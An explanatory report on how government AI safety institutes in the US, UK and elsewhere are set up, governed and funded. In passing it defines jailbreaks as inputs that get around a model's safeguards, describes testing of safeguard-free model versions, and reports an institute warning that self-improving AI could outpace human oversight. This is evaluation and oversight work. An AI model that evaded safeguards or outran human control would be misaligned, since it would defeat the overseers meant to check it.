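# Funding and Staffing of Government AI Safety Institutes

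## What government AI safety institutes do

An artificial intelligence (AI) safety institute is a government technical body that evaluates advanced AI models and supports standards for them, usually without any power to regulate. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, Japan opened a third in February 2024, and about a dozen governments now have one or a similar body. Their staff, largely researchers and engineers, test frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and share their findings with developers and their own governments. The company that built a model normally decides whether to release it.

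Two of the first three institutes have changed their names. The British one became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. The American one is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency in the US Department of Commerce. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in October 2026. This report calls it "the US center" under all three names.

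### Origins

The British institute grew out of a programme that had at least as much to do with economic growth as with safety. In April 2023 the UK government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*. (Foundation models are AI systems that are trained on very large data sets and have many uses.) Ministers modelled it on the country's COVID-19 Vaccines Taskforce and had it report directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary. They meant its money for AI infrastructure and public services, with the first pilots due within six months. Safety was also a stated priority, partly on the ground that businesses and the public would not adopt systems they did not trust. Ministers told Parliament that the body became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September.

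The idea then reached a wider audience at an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including China, signed a declaration there. According to the UK AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report*, eleven countries and the leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced an American institute on the first day, according to *US to launch its own AI safety institute* (Sandle and Shepardson, Reuters, 2023). The UK government launched its own institute on the second day and, in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, called it the world's first.

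Britain turned its taskforce's research team into the institute and left the work on public-sector uses and national AI capability with a ministry. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2023), in *At the Direction of President Biden*, gave AI safety work to an existing standards agency. The agency's list of tasks therefore began with standards for the safety, security and testing of models, followed by authenticating AI-generated content and providing test environments for outside researchers.

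Japan launched its AI Safety Institute on February 14, 2024. In *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024), the economy ministry, METI, provisionally listed the institute's duties as studying criteria and standards for safety evaluation, examining evaluation methods, and working with the British and American institutes. The list did not include testing frontier models. The Japan AI Safety Institute (2025) still described itself as supporting government and serving as a national hub that collects work from industry and universities.

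In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave several reasons for a government to do this work. Developers tested their own systems without a common standard of quality, and since most testing of the top models took place inside the companies, nobody outside could verify the results. Governments also needed to understand the technology before they could regulate it well. Finally, some tests require secret knowledge, because a tester can't judge whether a model would really help someone build a weapon without knowing what a weapon-builder would need. The first two reasons would equally support using a private auditor or a university laboratory with good access. The third points to a state body in particular, and it helps explain why national security has taken up a growing share of the institutes' work.

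### The first-wave model

By autumn 2024, seven jurisdictions had an AI safety institute or an equivalent. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) groups the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave" and identifies the traits they shared.

All three are technical institutions inside government. Araujo and colleagues thought this position helped them attract well-known researchers, obtain sensitive information from other agencies, and negotiate with companies that might expect tougher enforcement if they refused to cooperate. All three had a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI rather than for AI policy in general. Their job was to keep up with the most advanced models, which change faster than most things a ministry deals with, while a hospital regulator, for example, can deal with AI in hospitals. None had regulatory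 powers. The British department wrote this into its founding paper, and Araujo and colleagues saw it as an advantage because a body that cannot issue orders attracts less political conflict and needs less procedure.

The same study describes three functions, with evaluation at the centre of each.

- **Research** is mostly empirical. UK AISI, for instance, has worked on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular training or deployment setting.
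- **Standards** work turns test methods into guidance that others can follow. Here the countries differ. The US center had explicit ambitions to influence national and international standards, while Britain left the setting of standards to a separate hub under the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI.
- **Cooperation** covers agreements with companies and with other institutes, and joint scientific work such as the international report on AI risks that the Bletchley governments commissioned from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

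Some of this work was still mostly planned. When Araujo and colleagues wrote, only the British institute had published substantial evaluation work. The American institute had the most detailed plans and some signs of activity, and the Japanese institute had said it would not do its own research and development.

The European Union's AI Office, which opened in 2024, partly resembles these bodies. It has a unit for AI safety, evaluates general-purpose models and represents the EU at meetings of the institutes. But it is also a regulator under the EU's AI Act, with a remit that covers the whole AI market. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, but a company that does not follow it must prove that it complies with the Act in another, more burdensome way. A company that ignores guidance from the US center faces no such burden unless another law or a contract creates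 one.

Of the institutes' shared traits, the safety mandate has held up least well. When the U.S. Department of Commerce renamed the American institute in June 2025, it described the center as industry's main point of contact in government for testing and research on commercial AI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page repeats that description almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". A presentation by NIST (2026) in March listed the center's focus areas as the adoption of AI across the US economy, an international environment that favors American AI, competition with China, secure deployment, and protection from adversaries. The word "safety" does not appear in any of them. Araujo and colleagues had wondered whether France might begin a second wave of institutes that put more weight on innovation, and whether developing countries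 would find that approach attractive. The United States, one of the founding members, has since moved in that direction, though its center remains a technical government body without regulatory powers and still tests models.

### Evaluations, access and voluntary standards

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. In one common kind, testers try "jailbreaks", inputs meant to get around a model's safeguards, to see whether it produces harmful material it should refuse. In its early evaluations, UK AISI also tested whether models could help with cyber-attacks, had expert knowledge of chemistry and biology that someone could misuse, or could carry out long sequences of actions on their own in ways that people would find hard to control.

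The British department said that its evaluations were not pass/fail tests, that the institute would not declare any system safe, and that it would take no responsibility for release decisions. Araujo and colleagues, however, valued evaluations because a pass or a failure should lead to a predetermined action. These positions are compatible only if the developer or a regulator has committed to that action. The department also acknowledged at the start that evaluators may underestimate a system's capabilities. Finding a dangerous ability is strong evidence that the system has it, but failing to find one is weaker evidence that it is absent, and how much weaker depends on the time and skill that went into the search.

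In pre-deployment testing, a developer gives an institute access to a model so that the institute can evaluate it before public release. In 2024, for example, Anthropic let the British institute evaluate Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and the American institute received the results. Testing at this stage means the developer can still add safeguards before the public can use the model.

Institutes get this access through agreements with developers. In 2023 the leading companies pledged to give the British taskforce priority access to their systems, and the institute hoped to inherit the pledge. The American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and the U.S. Department of Commerce reported that the institute completed a pre-deployment test of a new model within its first year. In May 2026 NIST announced agreements with three more developers (*CAISI Signs Agreements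 Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*). By then the center had renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing agreements* (2026), the new agreements cover models both before and after release, and developers may hand over versions with reduced or no safeguards. Testers can use these versions to find out whether a model is able to answer questions it would otherwise refuse.

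The center's June 2025 mandate calls these agreements voluntary, according to a summary by SSTI, a US organisation that follows science and innovation policy. How well a voluntary system works has been disputed from early on. In April 2024, Politico reported that companies were failing to give the British institute the access they had promised, which the institute denied. Companies have reason to hesitate, because testing takes up their time shortly before a launch and sharing results between institutes across borders gives more people in more countries access to commercially sensitive information.

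A voluntary standard is an agreed technical method or practice that nobody has to follow unless a law or contract requires it. Japan aligned its guidelines for businesses with NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, a process for finding and reducing the risks of an AI system, though no American rule could require it to. The US center also issues voluntary guidance. In July 2024 it published draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models, which covers the likely kinds of attacker, thresholds of acceptable risk and protection against model theft. More recently, NIST announced the center's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. Testing contributes to this work because a measurement standard depends largely on tests that different laboratories can repeat with the same result.

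### Early criticisms

Araujo and colleagues also collected the objections that analysts were making by autumn 2024, with possible replies.

Some critics found the remit too narrow. Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued that companies can game common test methods, that these methods cover bias and unfairness poorly, and that testing a model in isolation reveals little about its effects in a school or a bank. Groups concerned with competitiveness objected that a focus on safety would slow innovation, especially in the United States, given its rivalry with China. The suggested response to both was for institutes to publish their order of priorities and say which problems they will take up later. This would address complaints about neglected subjects but would do little to answer the Ada Lovelace researchers' criticism of test methods, which also applies to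 safety testing. The British department had already conceded part of that criticism when it wrote that evaluations may have fundamental limits as a way to assess risk, and it planned to research AI's effects on society alongside the tests.

Others worried that the institutes would duplicate the work of other bodies and of each other. Bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) already write technical standards, the United Nations already includes the developing countries that the first institutes left out, and several institutes were preparing to run much the same general tests. Defenders answered that the standards bodies are slow because they consult widely, and that institutes can supply them with expertise and tested methods without replacing them. Countries could also specialise. Japan and the Netherlands, for example, might take up the governance of computing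 power because of their place in the semiconductor supply chain. Araujo and colleagues added that some overlap is useful as a second line of defence. They were less sure about specialisation, since institutes with different roles and competing national interests may find it harder to share information. The defenders' reply on standards seems sound as long as the institutes pass their work on to the standards bodies and have the staff to follow it through.

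The third worry was closeness to industry. An institute that depends on companies for access may grow reluctant to criticise them, and a working voluntary arrangement may reduce support for binding rules. Araujo and colleagues proposed transparency and a division of labour in which the institute does the science and another agency regulates. They also noted the opposing argument that a single agency with both the expertise and the powers might write better rules. The division of labour is incomplete where no regulator for frontier models exists to receive the science. Transparency depends on whether the institute may publish findings that a developer or the institute's own government would prefer to keep quiet.

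### What the work needs

The British department said its institute would depend on talent, computing power and access to frontier systems, and promised long-term funding. The UK AI Security Institute now lists much the same resources, including more than 100 technical staff, priority use of publicly funded supercomputers and access to leading models before release. The dispute over industry points to a fifth input besides money, skilled people, computing power and access to models, which is the freedom to report.

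With enough funding, an institute can hire researchers and buy computers, though a government pay scale or a hiring freeze may limit hiring. Only the developer can grant access to an unreleased model, whatever the institute's budget, and developers have little reason to give up the weeks before a launch to testers who lack the skill to find anything new. An institute without this access can test only what is already public. If it is not free to report its results, they may still help the developer and a few officials, but other researchers cannot check them and standards bodies cannot build on them.

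## Legal status and place in government

How easily a government can shrink, rename, move or abolish its AI safety institute depends largely on how the institute was created. Whoever made that decision can generally undo it. A minister, or the minister's successor, can close an institute set up by ministerial announcement, but only the legislature can repeal a law that establishes one. Most institutes are based on a ministerial decision. Several are part of an older agency or research body that has its own legal duties and interests.

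| Institute | Host | Legal basis | Who can move or close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US center | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | Commerce Secretary's decision, 2023 | Commerce Secretary or President |
| UK AISI | Science and technology department until July 2026, then the Cabinet Office | Ministers' decision, 2023 | Prime Minister |
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Government decision, 2024 | Government |
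| Singapore | Nanyang Technological University | Government designation of an existing centre, 2024 | Government, by withdrawing the designation |
| South Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Government decision, 2024; AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Science minister; only parliament can repeal the legal basis |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | Commission decision, 2024; AI Act | Commission can reorganise it; only EU lawmakers can remove its tasks |

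### The US center and Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, on October 30, 2023. The order does not mention an institute. Biden told the Commerce Secretary, acting through the director of NIST, to produce guidelines for safe AI systems and benchmarks for evaluating them, and he left the department to organise the work. Commerce Secretary Raimondo chose to create the American institute as a new unit inside NIST, and announced it two days after Biden signed the order. Her department described the step as taken at the President's direction.

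A cabinet secretary thus created the institute by administrative decision, using powers Congress had granted earlier. NIST itself exists by statute, and the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 requires it to support measurement methods and standards for trustworthy AI, whatever a president orders.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The revocation ended the order's instructions to agencies but did not by itself undo what they had done while it was in force. Raimondo's decision still stood, and so did NIST's duties under the 2020 Act.

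Three days later, Trump signed a second order that threatened the institute more directly. In Executive Order 14179, he told officials to review everything agencies had done under the Biden order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his AI policy. The Commerce Department could have used that review to close the institute, but kept it and renamed it in June 2025.

The revocation did, however, end a reporting requirement for companies training the largest models. Biden's order had used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial supply for national defence, to make them report to the government, including on the results of their safety tests. The institute had never depended on this requirement for access to models, but its voluntary agreements with developers were no longer accompanied by compulsory reporting.

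The center's survival in 2025 is therefore weak evidence that it is secure. The Commerce Secretary could have closed it without a vote in Congress, just as the department later renamed it twice without one. Congress has some control through the annual law that funds the department, which for years has required the department to notify the appropriations committees 15 days before it renames, relocates or reorganises an office. That gives members time to object, though they cannot block the change without passing a law. Some members have introduced bills to codify the center, writing its existence and duties into statute so that only a new law could abolish it.

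### The British reorganisation of July 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has even less separate legal status. It describes itself on its website as a directorate of the science and technology department, DSIT, which means it is a division of a ministry with no legal identity of its own. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the institute would get binding regulatory functions. The minister answered that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

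In Britain the prime minister decides how to divide work among departments, and can usually do so with a statement to Parliament. In UK Parliament's *Machinery of Government* (2025), a statement of two short paragraphs, Prime Minister Keir Starmer gave the Cabinet Office overall responsibility for a new digital identity scheme, effective immediately. If a minister holds powers by statute, the government may also need a legal order to transfer them. If a research directorate has no such powers, the prime minister can move it without a legal order.

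Andy Burnham broke up DSIT almost immediately after succeeding Starmer in July 2026. His government announced the change in a written statement on July 21, and the leader of the House of Lords said it would take practical effect that day "where possible", according to *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet* (Markson, 2026) in Civil Service World.

The Cabinet Office's July 22 fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), confirms the redistribution of DSIT's functions and the institute's transfer to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. It also announces an Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet (OPMC), which combines the prime minister's office with core parts of the Cabinet Office, but it does not place the institute there. A press release two days later, *AI to power change at the heart of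 government*, places the institute in the OPMC. The two accounts are compatible if the institute is among the Cabinet Office functions that the OPMC absorbed.

The change in reporting lines is clearer among ministers than at lower levels. Until July, the institute belonged to a department whose secretary of state sat in Cabinet and had technology as a main responsibility. The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, now attends Cabinet. He divides his time between the Cabinet Office and the enlarged business department, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*.

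According to the press release, a new AI Taskforce inside OPMC reports to Narayan and to the Cabinet Secretary, Antonia Romeo, the country's most senior civil servant. The taskforce's chair, Lord Vallance, reports directly to the prime minister. The government's announcements that week did not give equivalent reporting lines for the institute. In September the government made Jade Leung both vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

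Control of the budget is harder to establish, because neither the fact sheet nor the press release mentions the institute's money. The best clue is that Cat Little remained accounting officer of the Cabinet Office, the official who answers to Parliament for the department's spending (Markson, 2026, *Key officials appointed to lead No.10 North and OneGov Delivery Agency*). If the budget moved with the institute, Little now answers for it in place of DSIT's senior official.

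The chair of Parliament's Business and Trade Committee requested details of budget transfers the day after the announcement, according to a published summary of the committee's *Letter to the Secretary of State* (2026). Two weeks later, another committee chair, Chi Onwurah, complained that ministers had still not confirmed which DSIT teams were going where (Markson, *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup*, 2026).

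A prime minister can make such a change quickly, but the Institute for Government, a think tank, puts the upfront cost of a new department at £15 million or more and expects lost productivity to cost far more, Raconteur reported. In the same article, Matt Clifford, a former government adviser on AI, called the breakup of DSIT "a big mistake". Ian Hogarth, the AI institute's chair, also criticised the breakup, warning that civil servants leave when governments reorganise at random. But Hannah White, the think tank's chief executive, welcomed the new prime minister's office, which her commission had recommended in 2024.

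### Institutes inside an existing body

Japan, Singapore and South Korea each attached their institute to an organisation that already had staff, premises and a legal identity. This lets an institute start quickly, but the host may prioritise its other work, which can weaken the institute even if no one closes it.

Japan's institute sits in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that the economy ministry supervises. Araujo and colleagues describe it as established under the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation, a policy council at the centre of government. The descriptions differ because the agency houses the institute's staff, while the council is its political sponsor. The agency has its own founding law, but the institute is only one of its activities, so the government could probably close the institute without changing that law.

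In May 2024 Singapore designated the Digital Trust Centre, a research centre that had opened at Nanyang Technological University two years earlier, as its AI safety institute. A few months later, Araujo and colleagues could not yet tell whether the centre had taken on the work of an institute like the British one. If the government withdrew the designation, the university could keep the researchers and continue the centre's work under its old name, provided it found the money. Being employed by a university also puts some distance between the researchers and ministers.

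France has the loosest arrangement. Its institute, founded in January 2025, coordinates existing public bodies and is not a separate legal entity.

South Korea opened its institute in November 2024 within the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a large government-funded laboratory. The country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, gives the institute a legal basis. Under Article 12, the Minister of Science and ICT may operate an AI safety institute, whose tasks include analysing risks, studying evaluation methods and cooperating with other countries. A minister can cite this mandate when arguing for the institute's budget, but because the Act does not require the government to maintain the institute, a minister could also stop operating it without asking parliament to change the law.

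### The EU AI Office

The European Union comes closest to such an obligation, although its law protects the AI Office's work better than the Office itself. The European Commission, the EU's executive, created the Office by its own decision in January 2024, before the AI Act became law, and put it in the department for digital policy. The Act then gave the Commission the power to supervise providers of general-purpose models, and the Commission does this through the Office. It can demand documents, evaluate models, require a provider to reduce a serious risk, and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover.

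A future Commission could rename the Office, move it or cut its staff, but the Commission would still have to supervise these models unless the European Parliament and the member states' governments changed the Act. If the commerce secretary closed the US center, NIST would be left with only its general duties on AI standards, none of which requires it to test a particular company's model.

Having a statute behind it does not make the AI Office more independent of its political leaders. Its officials are Commission staff, and the Commission also promotes the European AI industry. The law makes it hard for the Commission to abandon the work, but the Commission can much more easily decide how vigorously to pursue it.

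### Influence and independence

The case for placing an institute near the head of government rests largely on events in Britain in the autumn of 2026. The two directors of the AI Security Institute wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham about the risk that AI systems could soon improve themselves with little human involvement. The institute published the letter on November 30 (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*), and Burnham read its main conclusion to a parliamentary committee that day. The directors believed, with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

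He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and said that the institute would publish details of new international standards before the next meeting of the G20 group of large economies. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out these commitments. Few technical units get such a response to a letter, but the institute's new position was probably only part of the reason. Burnham had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that weekend, and a cyber-attack had forced the work and pensions ministry's services offline the week before.

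Closeness to government may also help an institute get access to models. Press reports in September claimed that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until an American review was complete. In October Narayan announced that the institute was evaluating the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and credited conversations with the US government, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. He did not list every model under test. A minister who sits in Cabinet can do more than a laboratory director when another government restricts an institute's access to a developer's models, although Narayan conceded that a country relying on others' technology could not assume such access would be permanent.

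The drawback of being a directorate is that the institute gives up control over what it can say. The directors' letter became public because Burnham asked the institute to publish it, at a time when its warning supported his plan for a G20 agreement. Ministers would also decide whether to release a finding that embarrassed the government. The institute is now housed with a taskforce whose job is to spread AI through public services and the economy, so test results critical of a system the taskforce wants to adopt would be awkward to release. There is no sign in these events that ministers have held anything back, but a directorate has no legal right to publish over their objection.

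Distance also has drawbacks, because a university centre or a remote agency gives up some of the advantages that Araujo and colleagues saw in a place inside government, such as access to secret information. Naming an institute in a statute is not enough to protect its freedom to report, as the Korean and European cases show. The law could also require the institute to publish its results, with stated exceptions for security and trade secrets, and limit the grounds on which ministers may dismiss its director. An institute with those protections could work close to a prime minister at less risk to its independence.

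## Budgets and how to compare them

Congress gave the US center $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026. The British institute has about eight times as much a year. Published figures for both vary widely because writers use "funding" to mean a president's proposal, a legal ceiling, a total for several years, or everything a host agency spends on AI.

### How money reaches the US center

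A federal agency's budget begins as a proposal inside the executive branch, more than a year before the agency can spend the money. NIST sends its proposal to the Commerce Department, the department sends one to the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), and the president then sends Congress a single request. The request shows what the president wants, and Congress is free to ignore it. Work on different years' budgets overlaps. When Gates and Szakal briefed NIST's outside advisers in June (*NIST Budget Update*, 2026), the agency still had to get its FY2026 spending plan through review, bills for FY2027 were before Congress, and a proposal for FY2028 was in preparation.

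An authorization law establishes a program or caps what it may receive, but the money comes from a separate appropriation law, which covers one fiscal year (October 1 to September 30). News reports often confuse the two. In July 2026, the trade publication FedScoop wrote that a House bill "provides $20 million" a year for the center, and that its sponsor thought $100 million was closer to the real need (*CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). Both are authorization figures, so even if the bill became law, the center would receive only what Congress appropriated.

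NIST's money comes from the annual appropriations act for commerce, justice and science. The center draws on the largest of NIST's three accounts in the act, Scientific and Technical Research and Services, which pays for NIST's laboratories and held $1.249 billion in FY2026. The act sets the account's total, and the center's share appears in a joint explanatory statement, in which the House and Senate appropriations committees set out how agencies should divide the money.

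Such a statement has less legal force than the act, but agencies have good reason to follow it. For FY2026, Congress directed them to do so, asked for spending plans within 45 days, and barred them from cutting any listed program without the committees' approval, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. The House committee says in its report on the *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* that the arrangement depends on goodwill between Congress and the executive branch. If an agency ignores the committees, they may write detailed limits into the law and take away its freedom to move money (House Appropriations Committee, 2026).

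If Congress has not passed its annual spending bills by October 1, it can pass a continuing resolution, a temporary law that lets agencies keep spending at roughly the previous year's level. Without one, much of the government shuts down. Congress funded all of FY2025 through a continuing resolution, which helps explain why the center's budget stayed flat that year.

### The $10 million and the $55 million

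FedScoop reports that the center's $10 million for FY2026 was the same amount it received in each of the previous two years. Many accounts instead quote $55 million, the minimum Congress set for all of NIST's AI research.

The FY2026 statement, which Federal Budget IQ quotes, makes clear that the center's funding is part of the total for NIST's AI work. The committees directed "no less than $55,000,000" to NIST's AI research and measurement science, and said that "up to $10,000,000" was to expand this work through the center. MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal* also reads the smaller sum as part of the larger one, as does a letter to appropriators from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) that some two dozen other organisations signed. That leaves at least $45 million for AI work elsewhere in NIST, such as research on measurement methods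 in its laboratories.

NIST must spend at least $55 million on AI, but the instruction lets it give the center any amount up to $10 million.

NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* puts the agency's AI line for FY2026 at $56 million and the center's existing base at $11 million. Each figure is $1 million higher than in the committees' statement, so the difference between them is again $45 million. The extra million seems to have gone to the center, though NIST does not explain it. The difference between $10 million and $11 million is too small to matter for most purposes.

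An appropriation also differs from what an agency spends in the year. In FY2025 NIST had $51 million for AI but committed only $38.2 million of it to salaries, contracts, grants and other costs. It planned to commit $70 million in FY2026, about $14 million more than that year's appropriation, using money left over from earlier years. These figures cover the whole AI line, and the center's own spending may have changed differently. Still, they show that activity can be uneven even when appropriations are steady, and that factors other than a shortage of money can hold a program back.

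### The Technology Modernization Fund

The center had a second source of money in FY2025 and FY2026, the Technology Modernization Fund. Congress created the fund in 2017 to help civilian agencies replace old computer systems and improve their technology. Agencies apply for money for specific projects and receive it without waiting for the next appropriation. The General Services Administration (GSA) oversees the fund. By November 2026 the fund had put more than $1.1 billion into 74 projects at 34 agencies, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* (2026).

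The center's share was $10 million over two years. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that favours a larger center, calls the money a loan and says it was originally meant for developing good practice for managing AI risks, evaluating models for capabilities with both civilian and military uses, and helping federal agencies adopt AI securely. In June 2025, after the award, the center received a mandate broader than these purposes. IFP still counts the money as part of the center's budget because the work overlaps with the center's current duties.

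How much NIST must repay depends on the terms of the award. In February 2024 GSA changed the fund's general rules to require agencies to repay at least half of any new investment. In May 2025 it began prioritizing projects that would repay in full, with exceptions for urgent cybersecurity and modernization work. If the award was made between those dates, as its timing suggests, NIST would have to repay at least $5 million. The repayments would probably come out of later appropriations. In that case the fund has mainly let the center spend future money early, and the center's lasting gain is at most half of the award.

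In the budget submission, NIST lists a transfer of $4.3 million from GSA in FY2025 "for IT modernization". This may be the first payment, and it is a little under half of the $10 million. NIST lists no such transfer for FY2026, but the figures for that year are estimates and could omit a later payment.

| Fiscal year | Appropriation for the center | Technology Modernization Fund | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
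| 2024 | $10 million | None | $10 million |
| 2025 | $10 million | About $5 million | About $15 million |
| 2026 | Up to $10 million | About $5 million | About $15 million |
| 2027, as of early December 2026 | Temporary funding at about the 2026 rate | None scheduled | About $10 million a year |

The center therefore entered FY2027 with about a third less new money than the year before, although Congress had cut nothing. Another award of the same size looks unlikely because Congress gave the fund only $5 million for all agencies in FY2026, down from $1 billion in 2021. The fund can also lend out the money agencies repay, but $10 million is now a large request.

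### The proposed cut to NIST in FY2026

A $10 million center inside a billion-dollar agency depends heavily on what happens to the agency. The Trump administration asked Congress to cut NIST's $1.157 billion budget by $325 million in FY2026. MeriTalk reported that the administration objected to past NIST awards "for the development of curricula that advance a radical climate agenda". The laboratory account would have lost about $100 million, according to Federal Budget IQ's figures.

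Both chambers rejected the cut in committee. A House subcommittee proposed $1.28 billion for NIST, an increase of $123 million, and the Senate committee approved $1.6 billion (Friedman, *Senate appropriators advance fiscal 2026 spending bill*, 2025). The fiscal year began with a 43-day government shutdown, which ended with temporary funding until January 30, 2026 (COSSA, *Analysis of the Final FY 2026 CJS Appropriations Bills*, 2026). The House then passed a compromise bill by 397 votes to 28, and the Senate passed it by 82 to 15. The president signed it on January 23, almost four months into the fiscal year (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

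The law gave NIST $1.847 billion, which looks like a rise of 60%. Nearly all of the increase went to projects that individual members of Congress had chosen, many of them at universities and other outside institutions. Gates and Szakal separate these from the rest of the budget:

| NIST budget, $ million | FY2025 law | FY2026 law | FY2027 request | FY2027 House committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory programs | 857.2 | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |
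| Manufacturing programs | 212.0 | 212.0 | 37.0 | 212.0 |
| NIST's own buildings | 87.8 | 128.0 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
| Projects chosen by members of Congress | 0 | 663.2 | 0 | 274.6 |
| Total | 1,157.0 | 1,847.1 | 854.0 | 1,299.8 |

Excluding those projects, NIST's budget grew by about 2%, and its laboratory funding fell by $13 million. Congress rejected the administration's cut and protected AI funding within a slightly smaller laboratory budget, but the increase did not give NIST's leaders hundreds of millions of dollars to draw on for the center. IFP estimates that about 70% of the laboratory account is flexible, so NIST could shift some of it to the center if it spent less on other programs.

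### The unsettled budget for FY2027

For FY2027 the administration proposed to cut NIST's budget again and to more than double the center's. It asked for $853.9 million for the agency, $993 million less than the year before. About two-thirds of the reduction came from leaving out projects that members of Congress add for a single year. Excluding those projects, NIST would still have lost 28% of its FY2026 budget, including all federal money for a network of centers that advises small manufacturers. The Office of Management and Budget also repeated its complaint in the budget about wasteful awards for curricula.

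AI was the only NIST program for which the administration requested an increase. NIST planned to spend $11 million of the additional $16 million for the center on rapid testing of American and foreign systems, and the other $5 million on research and published evaluations of frontier models. The increase would raise the center's budget from a base of $11 million to $27 million, close to the $26 million that IFP estimated for a minimal version of the center.

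NIST's budget office put the figure at $28 million about two months later. The gap probably arises because the AI line would rise by $17 million from its FY2026 level, but by only $16 million once NIST has adjusted that level for inflation.

The same request would cut NIST's biotechnology program by 35% and its cybersecurity and privacy program by 5%, both adjusted for inflation. The center tests models for biological and cyber risks and can consult NIST's specialists in both fields. If NIST shrinks, the center might have to hire staff or contractors for some of the help that colleagues now provide, which would use up part of its budget increase.

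The House committee proposed less for the center but more for the agency as a whole. It voted 32 to 28 for a bill that includes $1.3 billion for NIST, according to the University of Washington's *CJS Bill Clears House Appropriations Committee*. In its report, the committee set aside "up to" $15 million for the center, $5 million more than in FY2026. Part of the $15 million must go to a new grant program on the security of AI chips and ways to verify their location. The committee did not say how much, so the increase may add little to the center's own testing, or nothing if the grants take $5 million.

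The Senate has taken longer. Its appropriations chair, Susan Collins, released the text of a commerce, justice and science bill on November 12, according to the law firm Akin in *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). By November 30 the House had passed three of the year's twelve appropriations bills and the Senate had passed none (IBTimes UK, *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*).

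Until Congress agrees, the center depends on a stopgap that President Trump signed on September 2 and that expires on December 11. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) describes another extension as the most likely outcome. The White House has sent Congress a list of exceptions for a stopgap lasting until March 31, 2027. *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (Akin, 2026) mainly highlights those for defence and NASA's lunar program.

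An extension to that date would keep the center at about its FY2026 rate for half of the fiscal year and leave the final sum to a new Congress, in which Democrats will control both chambers from January. The center has neither the $27 million nor the $15 million, so its managers can't safely hire on the assumption that it will get either.

### The British budget and the American comparison

People most often associate the British institute with the £100 million from April 2023, which was initial funding for an earlier taskforce with a wider remit. When the government founded the institute that November, it promised to maintain the taskforce's 2024–25 funding level each year until the end of the decade, as long as the institute could show that it still needed the money. The £100 million is therefore not the institute's annual budget and can't reliably be used to calculate it.

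Two press comparisons with the US center give a better idea of the current level of funding, although they seem at first to disagree. In November 2026 the Associated Press wrote that the US center's budget was about one-eighth of the British institute's (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). A few months earlier, the AI policy publication Transformer wrote that the British institute had "almost six times the funding" (*Making CAISI the AI agency we need*).

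The two comparisons start from different American figures. The Associated Press used the $10 million appropriation, and eight times that is $80 million. Transformer added half of the Technology Modernization Fund loan to reach about $15 million, and almost six times that is a little under $90 million. Both comparisons imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million a year, or £60 million to £68 million at an assumed $1.33 to the pound. Rounding or a different exchange rate could account for the remaining difference.

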